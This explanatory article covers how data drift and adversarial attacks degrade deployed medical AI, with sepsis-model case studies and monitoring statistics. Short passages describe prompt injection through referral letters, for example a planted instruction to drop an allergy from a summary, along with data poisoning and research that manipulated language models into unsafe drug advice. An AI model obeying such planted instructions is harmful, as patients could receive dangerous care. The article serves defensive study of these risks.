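# Data drift and adversarial attacks in deployed medical AI: how they cause patient-safety errors and how hospitals detect them

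## How changed or manipulated inputs lead to patient harm

Data drift and adversarial attacks can both make a medical AI model start giving wrong answers with no visible fault in its software. Data drift is a change over time in the data that reach the model, such as when the patient population ages, a scanner gets new software, or the hospital adopts new diagnosis codes. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters the data. Both can harm patients because clinicians act on the model's output, for example by ordering a biopsy, starting an antibiotic, or not intervening because no alert appeared.

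### What a deployed model is, and why it goes out of date

Developers fit a clinical model to past cases with known outcomes, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. A hospital then runs the model on new patients, usually without changing those numbers.

Many such models are risk scores computed from the health record. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) runs one called the Care Assessment Needs score, or CAN, on more than five million veterans. It is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of items such as age, blood pressure and recent hospital stays into a probability that the patient will enter hospital or die within 90 days. Image classifiers similarly compute a number from the pixels of a mammogram or chest X-ray, and the image counts as suspicious if that number is above a chosen threshold. Language-model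 tools take in text and produce text, such as a summary of a patient's record or a suggested treatment.

A frozen model keeps the patterns of the time and place its training data came from. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, point out that classic machine-learning theory assumes that training data and later data come from the same distribution, and that this assumption does not hold in practice. A language model's knowledge can also become outdated, so a model that nobody updates after a guideline changes may still apply the old criteria.

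When a model moves to a new hospital, its inputs can immediately differ from its training data. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that an X-ray classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of the share of abnormal images it catches and the share of its alerts that are correct) fell from 0.831 in the training setting to 0.653 at a general hospital. Abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training set but 27.9% of the hospital's images. Many of the missed cases had rib or collarbone fractures, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training examples. The paper also lists different scanners and imaging protocols as possible causes.

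### Data drift, concept drift and prevalence shift

Data drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of a model's inputs, relative to a reference period. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found that the share of women whom an AI system would have recalled for further tests roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment. The upgrade had changed the images, while the AI system stayed the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 sites, which did not affect anyone's care, revealed a shift in the data that called for a new threshold.

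Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and outcome, so that the same input implies a different risk. For example, fever can be a sign of bacterial sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that Covid-19 brought in many patients with fever from a viral disease, which changed how likely a fever was to indicate bacterial sepsis, and that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis alert in April 2020.

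Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), how common the predicted condition is among the patients the model scores. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) report that 3.8% of veterans with a CAN score from December 2016 were hospitalized or died within 90 days, compared with 3.0% of those with a score from December 2020. Most of the drop came with the pandemic and may not reflect better health, since quarantine can also keep people out of hospital.

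Terms for these changes vary between papers. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines and devices regulator. It uses "covariate drift" for data drift and "target drift" for both prevalence shift and changes in how hospitals label the outcome. Finlayson and colleagues use "dataset shift" for all of these.

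These changes often occur together. Covid-19 vaccination made the disease rarer and changed how likely an infected person was to die, so Rotalinti and colleagues count it as a change in both prevalence and concept. It therefore helps to have a separate term, performance drift, for any change over time in a model's measured accuracy or calibration, whatever the cause. A hospital that sees accuracy fall can tell that something has changed, but learns very little about what.

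### Adversarial examples, prompt injection and data poisoning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the model give a wrong output, often through changes too small for a person to notice. In a hospital, an attacker might adjust the pixels of a scan so that a classifier labels a malignant tumour "benign". The attack changes the input but not the model, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the glossary and taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, places it at deployment time.

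Prompt injection is an attack on language models. The software combines the tool designer's instructions with outside material, such as a referral letter, in a single run of text. The model can then treat a sentence in the letter as an instruction instead of as data. That sentence might instruct the tool to leave an allergy out of its summary. Vassilev and colleagues call the injection direct when the tool's user types the text, and indirect when an attacker plants it in something the tool will read, such as the letter.

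Data poisoning happens while developers are still training the model. An attacker who controls part of the training data corrupts it so that the finished model errs in a way the attacker has chosen. A targeted attack changes the predictions for only a small number of chosen cases, so the model can still do well on an ordinary accuracy test.

### How to measure a model's errors

An alert model's sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom it raises an alert. Its specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it raises no alert. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, so it measures what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears, which is how likely the alert is to be right. Sensitivity and specificity alone don't give this likelihood, because it also depends heavily on how common the condition is.

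Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 patients. If 100 of them have the condition, the alert fires for 80 of these and also for 90 of the 900 patients without it. If only 20 of the 1,000 have the condition, the same model gives very different results:

| | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
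| True alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Patients missed | 20 | 4 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |

The total number of alerts goes down, so a team that only counted alerts might think that things had improved.

An alert multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. At 10% prevalence, an alert raises the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, a 47% probability of disease. At 2% prevalence, it raises them from 1:49 to 8:49, a 14% probability. The multiplier is the same in both cases, so the probability after an alert is lower only because the disease was less common to begin with.

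This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant when prevalence changes, but they may not. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* argues that the underlying difference between sites is the prevalence of a disease's causes. If the mix of causes changes, patients with the disease may look different in the data, and sensitivity can also change.

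Kolla and colleagues applied the original weights of the VA's CAN score, which predicts hospitalization or death, to the patients of each year from 2016 to 2020. For the tenth of veterans with the highest predicted risk, sensitivity stayed near 48%, but positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, with an estimated 18,288 more false positives. CAN is a percentile rank, so the top tenth contains a tenth of the patients every year, however healthy they are. When fewer patients are hospitalized or die, more of that tenth must be false alarms.

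Models that give a graded risk need two further measures. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a risk of 0.8, about 80% of them have the condition.

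A model can rank patients well by risk (high AUROC) while the risks it predicts are wrong (poor calibration). Halving every predicted risk, for example, would not change AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which may underpredict risk in a hospital where 20% do. They also cite a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which ranking held steady but calibration decayed. The VA score's AUROC also stayed stable, but its predicted risks did not match outcomes in the highest-risk groups, where clinical decisions depend on them most.

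### From a wrong output to a harmed patient

A wrong prediction harms a patient only when someone acts on it or fails to act because of it. In the simplest case, sensitivity falls, more ill patients go without a warning, and some of them are diagnosed late or not at all. The amount of harm depends on whether staff would have found the illness anyway. In the VA, sensitivity fell from 50.2% to 48.0% between the 2019 and 2020 scores. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this meant about 3,534 fewer veterans were marked as high-risk before a hospital stay or death, although the statistical uncertainty is wide enough to include no change.

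Many treatments start when a patient's predicted risk passes a fixed threshold. Rotalinti and colleagues note that data drift can change how many patients cross that threshold even when the model still ranks them correctly by risk. As a result, patients can miss treatment they need or receive it needlessly.

A fall in specificity leads to unnecessary follow-up tests, anxiety and avoidable treatment. The tripled recall rate in the mammography study would have exposed many healthy women to these harms. However, the evaluation was retrospective and no one was recalled because of the AI system's decisions, so the study demonstrated a vulnerability rather than actual harm.

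False alerts also harm patients by causing alert fatigue. At a positive predictive value of 14%, there are about six false alerts for each true one. A nurse who has answered six false alerts may respond more slowly to the seventh, even if that patient has sepsis. The patient's care is then delayed, although the model's measured sensitivity has not changed. False alerts draw staff away from other patients too. Kolla and colleagues think a surge of sepsis alerts early in the pandemic probably disrupted care or made poor use of rapid-response teams.

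Clinicians can also trust a model too much. Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence from mammography that overreliance on a computer-aided detection system made radiologists worse at finding disease, an effect known as automation bias. When this happens, a model's errors do more harm than one would expect from its accuracy figures, because the clinicians who should catch them are less likely to.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes experiments in which researchers manipulated language models into recommending ibuprofen for patients with renal disease, whose kidneys the drug can damage further, and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. No patient received this advice. The paper also warns that language models can produce plausible justifications for wrong conclusions, which makes the errors hard for a non-specialist to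 spot.

### Errors without an aim and errors by design

Drift causes unintended errors. A scanner upgrade alters every image from that scanner, so the resulting errors usually affect many patients at once, and their direction depends on how the change shifts the predictions. An attacker chooses the error and may also choose the patient, by altering one person's scan or letter. Vassilev and colleagues use the term integrity violation for a system forced into outputs that serve the attacker's objective. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* lists financial gain, insurance fraud and the wish for favourable clinical trial results among the possible motives, but this list is not evidence of how often anyone acts on them.

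Guan and colleagues make a related distinction between "soft failure", a gradual decline as the data shift, and "hard failure", in which a single anomalous input, adversarial or merely corrupted, causes a sudden and serious error. However, speed does not reliably distinguish drift from attack, because drift can also be sudden. Rotalinti and colleagues describe gradual drift over five to ten years and abrupt drift within days or weeks, and the mammography upgrade caused an abrupt change without an attack.

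The number of patients affected matters more for detection. Drift that affects many patients tends to change totals and averages, such as the recall rate or the mean of a laboratory value. One altered scan among ten thousand barely changes those figures, so a hospital that monitors them closely can still miss it.

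## Listing what can change in a model's inputs

A hospital team can begin by listing every input the model reads. For each input, the team records where the value comes from, what could change it, who would know about the change beforehand, and who can write to it. Recording who would know beforehand is useful because hospitals plan many of the changes that cause drift, but the people who order a new scanner or schedule a software upgrade often don't know that a model depends on it. Recording who can write to an input helps with security, because anyone with that access can influence the model's output.

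A partly filled list for a hospital with a sepsis model, a CT classifier and a tool that summarizes letters might look like this:

| Input | Comes from | What could change it | Who would know beforehand | Who can write to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis codes | Clinicians and coding staff | A new code version, new billing rules | Coding department | Clinicians, coders, record-system administrators |
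| Blood count | Laboratory analyser | A new analyser, new units, faster or slower sampling | Laboratory manager | Laboratory staff, the software that transfers results |
| Temperature, blood pressure | Bedside monitor or nurse | New monitors, a new charting form | Nursing and equipment managers | Nurses, monitor software |
| Antibiotic orders | Prescribers | A new sepsis protocol, a drug shortage | Pharmacy | Prescribers, pharmacists |
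| CT image | Scanner and image archive | A software upgrade, a new scan protocol | Radiology department | Archive administrators, staff who upload outside scans |
| Referral letter | Another clinic | A new template, a new referring clinic | Often nobody at the hospital | Anyone who can send the hospital a document |

The referral letter is the most exposed input here because people outside the hospital write it and the language model reads it as text, so it could contain a prompt injection. If developers later retrain a model on stored records, anyone with write access to those records could also poison the training data by planting errors.

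The list has to show each input as the software stores it, because one measurement can be split across several database codes. In *AI Gone Astray* (2022), Yang, Karstens and colleagues needed six codes to cover temperature in one hospital's intensive-care records, three for Fahrenheit and three for Celsius, and nine to cover systolic blood pressure. If a ward switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius, one code goes empty and another fills up, even though the patients' temperatures have not changed.

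Hospitals already do some of this work when they install a model. Epic Systems, a US company that sells health-record software, supplies a widely used sepsis model whose inputs include diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at the Mass General Brigham hospitals had to match each input to a local equivalent before the hospitals could train the model's second version on their own data. Those matches provide the entries for the "comes from" column.

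The training data's documentation can help with the next column. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks publishers of health datasets to describe any known or expected changes in the population, medical practice, and the devices and software that collected the data. In the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues advise hospitals to set up a committee with mixed expertise and work through a checklist of possible changes with the model's developer.

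### Codes and record software

Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston switched from the ninth revision, ICD-9, to the tenth, ICD-10, in October 2015. ICD-9 has about 13,000 codes and ICD-10 about 68,000.

A model commonly gives each code a column that contains 1 if the patient has the code and 0 otherwise, and learns a weight for each column. After the switch, a patient with diabetes has a 0 in the old diabetes column and a 1 in a new column for which the model never learned a weight. The software still runs normally, but the model calculates the risk as if the patient did not have diabetes.

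Translating both sets of codes into broader groups, such as "diseases of the circulatory system", may not fully remove the effect of the code switch. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) grouped the codes this way for 239,246 admissions to Beth Israel between 2008 and 2019. They trained separate models for each year to predict death in hospital, then tested each model on every year. The models still did best when the training and test years were both before the switch or both after it.

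The groups had kept their names but no longer contained the same cases. For example, the share of "cardiovascular system" procedures fell after the switch, and the share of "imaging" rose. The relation between some groups and death also changed, which is concept drift, while the overall share of patients who died stayed stable. The database obscures exact dates to protect privacy, so an admission's year can be off by one. The researchers warn that this may make the break look sharper than it was, but their main conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with three-year periods.

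Smaller code changes can also harm models. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* reports that new ICD-10 codes introduced during the pandemic hurt prediction models trained on earlier codes. It also lists lost data connections among the long-term problems to plan for.

### Laboratory methods and imaging equipment

A laboratory can replace a test without telling the people who run models that use it. At Beth Israel, the number of influenza samples recorded under one test method fell from 4,214 in 2008–2010 to zero in 2017–2019. A model that used that test as an input would have received no results from it in the later period, however many patients had influenza.

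When a hospital changes how quickly it draws and processes blood, it also changes how many patients get a usable score in time. The second version of Epic's model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore those scores. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare and 30.1% at the University of Michigan.

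For images, the checklist in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* covers new types of data-acquisition devices upstream of the model. The team also needs to list software changes, since the mammography upgrade that tripled an AI system's recall rate was a software upgrade. *Addressing unmet clinical needs in treatment-resistant breast cancer* lists slice thickness, contrast administration and the image reconstruction algorithm as further sources of variation. In digital pathology, where a model reads scanned tissue slides, the way a laboratory fixes, cuts and stains the tissue can also alter the image.

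*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, which found that 81% were less accurate on data from outside their development setting and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 of AUROC. These figures compare accuracy across places rather than over time, and the places differed in patients as well as scanners, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how much accuracy it would lose by replacing a scanner.

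### Patient mix and clinical practice

A hospital's patients change when it opens a cancer unit, merges with another hospital or stops elective surgery. Managers know about such plans months ahead. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that Epic's model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more patients with cancer. The comparison covered nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. If so, a hospital that takes on sicker patients should expect its model to get worse, although the comparison between hospitals doesn't test this directly.

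Changes in clinical practice are easier to overlook because some inputs record what clinicians do. An antibiotic order, for example, shows that a doctor already suspects an infection. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as a predictor. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model's accuracy was no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before a patient's treatment or medical tests. This means a new prescribing policy could change the model's scores even if the patients stayed the same, though the result doesn't itself demonstrate drift.

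A model's alerts can also change the medical practice it depends on. If they prompt doctors to order more cultures or antibiotics, more patients may meet an automated definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues mention this risk in their 2026 validation but found that sepsis rates stayed consistent with earlier ones after hospitals switched to the new version, though all of those hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

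### Sepsis models rebuilt on records from 2008–2019

In 2022, the health news outlet STAT and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) investigated how a decade of such changes would affect sepsis prediction. Epic's model and a competing model from Dascena were not publicly available, so Yang and colleagues built their own models from the published lists of inputs. They trained and tested these models on the records of about 50,000 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel, the hospital whose code switch Fernández-Narro and colleagues later studied.

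The Dascena-type models use six vital signs and the patient's age. The Epic-type models use more than 40 kinds of input, including chronic diagnoses, laboratory results and medication. Each model used 24 hours of data to predict whether sepsis would begin six hours later. For both sets of inputs, the team tried a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which processes the data hour by hour and carries information forward.

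All the models in the table below learned from patients treated in 2008–2010. The team then tested them on other patients from those years and on patients from three later periods, without updating them. To find out how much the diagnosis codes mattered, it also trained Epic-type models without the nine diagnoses that relied on ICD codes, such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease. The figures are AUROCs, averaged over three runs:

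| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epic-type, recurrent network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Same, without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic-type, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Same, without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena-type, recurrent network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
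| Dascena-type, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The Epic-type network's performance fell close to chance. It lost 0.204 with the diagnosis codes but only 0.045 without them, and the large drop came in the period that includes the switch to ICD-10. Yang and colleagues conclude that the switch was a major cause of the decline in the Epic-type models. Their results support this for the network but not for the logistic regression, which lost about as much with the codes (0.080) as without them (0.082).

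They don't explain the difference. One possibility is that the network processed diagnoses together with age, sex and ethnicity, so an unfamiliar pattern of codes could also disturb what it computed from the other three. In a logistic regression, each input contributes separately to the score.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this problem. When the team pooled all the years and randomly split the patients into training and test groups, the Epic-type network had an AUROC of 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. The codes added almost nothing in that test, but they were the network's main weakness in the test over time. A hospital could use this kind of comparison to decide which inputs to leave out of a model.

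Clinical practice at Beth Israel also changed. The study used a common research definition, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. It counted an infection as suspected when a patient had both an antibiotic order and a sample sent for microbiological testing. Between the first and last periods, staff took 57% fewer swabs, 86% fewer screening samples for the resistant bacterium MRSA and 16% fewer blood cultures. Sampling in the first ten hours of a stay fell, mostly during the day, but antibiotic use did not change much.

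Over the same years, the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours into the stay. Patients may not have been falling ill later, because taking a sample later is enough to make the recorded onset later. The outcome label had therefore changed, and part of the measured decline may come from that change rather than from worse predictions. Yang and colleagues did not estimate how much. Clinicians told them that the hospital's acquisitions and partnerships might have changed its patients and, through them, its sampling practice. If so, a merger belongs in the input list's "what could change it" column for microbiology samples as well as for age or diagnosis.

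The study did not test the commercial products. Its most striking result comes from a recurrent network, while the first version of Epic's model was a form of logistic regression. The model in the table closest to Epic's fell from 0.706 to 0.626, a real loss that still left it well above chance. The team couldn't find every Epic input in the database, and it didn't update the models for a decade, though a hospital could. The results show that models built on such inputs are vulnerable, but not that Epic's or Dascena's product failed or that a patient was harmed.

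### Epic's model when Covid-19 arrived

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's commercial sepsis model in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020, a period that included the first weeks of the pandemic. They treated a score of 6 or more as an alert, with at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the hospitals by the date of their first Covid-19 case.

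Three weeks before the first case, the 24 hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, so about 9% of patients triggered an alert. Three weeks after it, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634 and the number of alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363 a day, so 21% of patients triggered one.

The percentage rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective operations, and the patients who stayed away were healthier on average than those who remained. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14.4% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The actual share was 20.5% because there were also 410 more alerts a day. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital suspended the alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission.

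This was data drift, because the mix of patients had changed abruptly. It is unknown whether the model also became less accurate, because the study did not check which alerts were correct. Many of the new patients were very ill, and more than a quarter of those hospitalized with Covid-19 in the first wave moved to intensive care or died. Even a correct alert could be a nuisance, however. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, and that response may not suit a patient with a viral one.

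The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals but followed no consistent pattern at smaller ones.

### Poor accuracy at a new site is a separate problem

Epic's sepsis model had performed badly at Michigan before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalizations there between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

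The study shows that the model did poorly at a hospital it had not been developed for. This isn't evidence of drift, because the study has no earlier period at Michigan in which the model did well and so can't show a decline over time. Part of the gap between these results and Epic's own figures comes from how sepsis was defined. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise.

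A local test before launch can catch a model that doesn't suit the site, but it can't rule out later drift, which may begin soon after the test.

### What studies have found about Epic's later version

Epic released the second version of its model in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it with their own historical data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems that had adjusted it this way, and compared it with the first version at the same sites. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

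False alerts remained common. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26%. The threshold needed was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different number of alerts.

Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at Mass General Brigham from March to August 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, it had an AUROC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition. It also seems to depend less on what clinicians already suspect, since its AUROC under that definition did not drop when the team used only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. However, the AUROC fell to 0.75 with scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

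The team calculated accuracy week by week and detected no drift. But less than six months is too short to reveal a slow decline like the one in the STAT and MIT study, and the hospitals did not change the model or its training during that time. How accurate this version will remain over several years is still unknown. According to Epic's figures for August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

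### Six models that kept their ranking

Some models hold up well for years. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, followed models for acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes. They trained a separate set of three models for each hospital on earlier records, then tested them on records from 2018 to 2021 at the community hospital and from 2019 to 2021 at the specialist centre.

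None of the six models showed a significant change in AUROC from year to year. For sepsis at the community hospital, the AUROC was 0.963 in 2018 and 0.956 in 2021, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. The developers had removed inputs that usually appear only after a clinician suspects the condition, which may have made the models less sensitive to changes in clinical practice, though the study did not test this.

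Although the model's ranking stayed stable, staff at the community hospital saw sepsis alerts for a larger share of patients, up from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021. The share of patients with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. Even if the model had caught every case, its positive predictive value would have been only about 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The rise in alerts began before the pandemic. At the specialist hospital, the share of patients with an alert stayed at about 13%.

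The researchers think the extra alerts at the community hospital are probably linked to the growing number of observations in its patient records. Records also grew at the specialist hospital, but alerts didn't increase there, so this can't be the whole explanation. Calibration also shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital, but not for kidney injury. The researchers suspect the outcome labels caused this, because they identified sepsis and delirium from ICD codes at discharge, and kidney injury from fixed clinical criteria that rely on laboratory values.

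They also calculated net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones, and found no significant difference between years at the thresholds that mattered to clinicians. These results are reassuring, but they come from a simulation on past records, so no clinicians responded to the alerts. The authors include staff of Dedalus HealthCare, a health-software company, and they tested their own models. Because the two hospitals differed so much, the authors recommend setting up monitoring separately at each site.

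## Watching inputs and predictions before outcomes are known

The most direct way to monitor a model is to check its predictions against what later happened to the patients. This requires outcome labels, which can arrive late, cost money or never arrive. The VA's CAN score predicts events over the next 90 days, so nobody can fully check today's predictions for three months. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a patient later goes elsewhere for care, the outcome may be in another organization's records.

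The label for a scan is often an expert's reading, and Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) note in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that a steady supply of readings can be too expensive. Software can instead extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, but data drift can make that software less accurate too. They give the example of obese patients, whose clinical notes tend to be more negative in tone. If a hospital starts seeing more of these patients, the extracted labels may get worse, and the hospital can then no longer trust the accuracy it measures with them.

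Inputs and predictions are available as soon as the model runs, so a hospital can compare this month's with those from an earlier period without knowing how any patient fared. A difference shows that the data have changed, but not that the predictions are wrong. Kore and colleagues suggest treating a difference as a signal to pay for new labels.

Monitoring inputs can also reveal that a team is checking the wrong sample. Suppose 8% of a model's alerts are wrong for men and 20% are wrong for women. Each month the team checks alerts for 90 men and 10 women, to match the hospital's patients, and finds that 9.2% are wrong. If the hospital's patients become 90% women and the team keeps drawing the old sample, it will still find 9.2%, although the true figure is now 18.8%.

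### Choosing what to compare

A monitor needs a reference window, the period whose data count as normal. One option is the period of the training data. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) reports that two blood measurements, lactate and albumin, differed from the training data in 2021 but not in 2023, and attributes the difference to Covid-19. A fixed reference makes slow drift visible because small changes add up over the years. But after a permanent change, such as new laboratory equipment, the alarms continue until the team chooses a new reference.

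The reference window can also move forward in time. Kore and colleagues compared X-rays from one 30-day period with X-rays from an earlier one, leaving a 30-day gap between them. This method detects sudden changes well, and the alarms stop once the new data become part of the reference. It can miss slow drift, because periods so close together look much alike. Fernández-Narro and colleagues list seasonal variation among the causes of changing data, so a hospital that compares January with July may get an alarm every winter. Comparing January with the previous January avoids this.

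The team must also decide how much time each window covers. A shorter window lets the team spot a change sooner but contains fewer patients, so chance differences are larger. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used 14-day windows at seven Toronto hospitals, partly because the average patient stayed just under two weeks. Kore and colleagues had to lengthen their windows early in the pandemic, when too few people came in for X-rays.

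The variables to watch are the inputs listed in the previous section. The team can track how often each value is missing as well as the values themselves, because a ward can order a test less often without any change in the typical result. The team can also watch the predictions, but their average may hide a change. Lenders monitor credit-scoring models in much the same way, and in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) warn that two inputs can change at once and push the predicted risk in opposite directions, leaving the average unchanged.

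Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, found that simple measures such as the mean and spread of pixel values weren't enough to tell chest X-rays from other medical images. Researchers therefore first use a neural network to compress each image into a shorter list of numbers, then compare the lists.

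### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) compares how patients are spread over a set of bins, such as ranges of a laboratory value. If bin j held a share q_j of patients in the reference window and holds a share P_j now, then

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j)

A bin whose share hasn't changed adds zero. Any other bin adds a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose that 60% of patients used to have normal lactate, 30% had raised lactate and 10% had high lactate, and that the shares are now 45%, 35% and 20%:

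| Lactate | Reference share | Current share | P − q | ln(P / q) | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 60% | 45% | −0.15 | −0.288 | 0.043 |
| Raised | 30% | 35% | +0.05 | 0.154 | 0.008 |
| High | 10% | 20% | +0.10 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | | 0.120 |

The PSI is about 0.12. More than half of it comes from the smallest bin, which doubled.

The population stability index (PSI) ignores the order of the bins, as Tom (2022) points out in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*. If some patients with normal lactate moved into the "high" bin, the PSI would be the same as if they had moved into a "raised" bin of the same size. The index also misses changes within a bin, and its value depends on the number of bins and their boundaries. If a bin was empty in the reference window but isn't now, as would happen with a new diagnosis code, the PSI is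 infinite.

### Tests that compare whole distributions

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two cumulative distributions, which show the share of patients at or below each value. In the lactate example, the cumulative shares were 60%, 90% and 100% and are now 45%, 80% and 100%. The test statistic is the largest gap, here 15 percentage points. Software then calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed. The test can also use the actual lactate values, without grouping them into bins.

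The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs values that have an order, so it doesn't suit inputs such as the ward or the type of admission. It can also miss rare but extreme errors. If a unit mix-up gives 1% of patients an absurd result, it changes the cumulative shares by at most one percentage point, however absurd the result is.

In very large samples the opposite problem occurs. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank with 100,000 customers, where the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. This change is trivial, but its p-value is 0.15%, which is highly significant. They suggest measuring the size of the change instead. One such measure is the overlap between the two periods, calculated by taking the smaller of the two periods' shares in each bin and adding them up. For lactate this is 45% + 30% + 10% = 85%, which clinicians can understand without training in statistics.

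Testing one variable at a time can also miss changes in which values occur together. For example, fever and a fast heart rate might usually occur in the same patients in one period and in different patients in the next. If each remained as common as before, separate tests would find no change, even though the model would be receiving combinations that were rare in its training data.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the variables together. It starts with a function k that measures how similar two patients are, close to 1 if they're nearly identical and close to 0 if they're very different. Let x and x′ be random patients from the reference window and y and y′ random patients from the current one. Then

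MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

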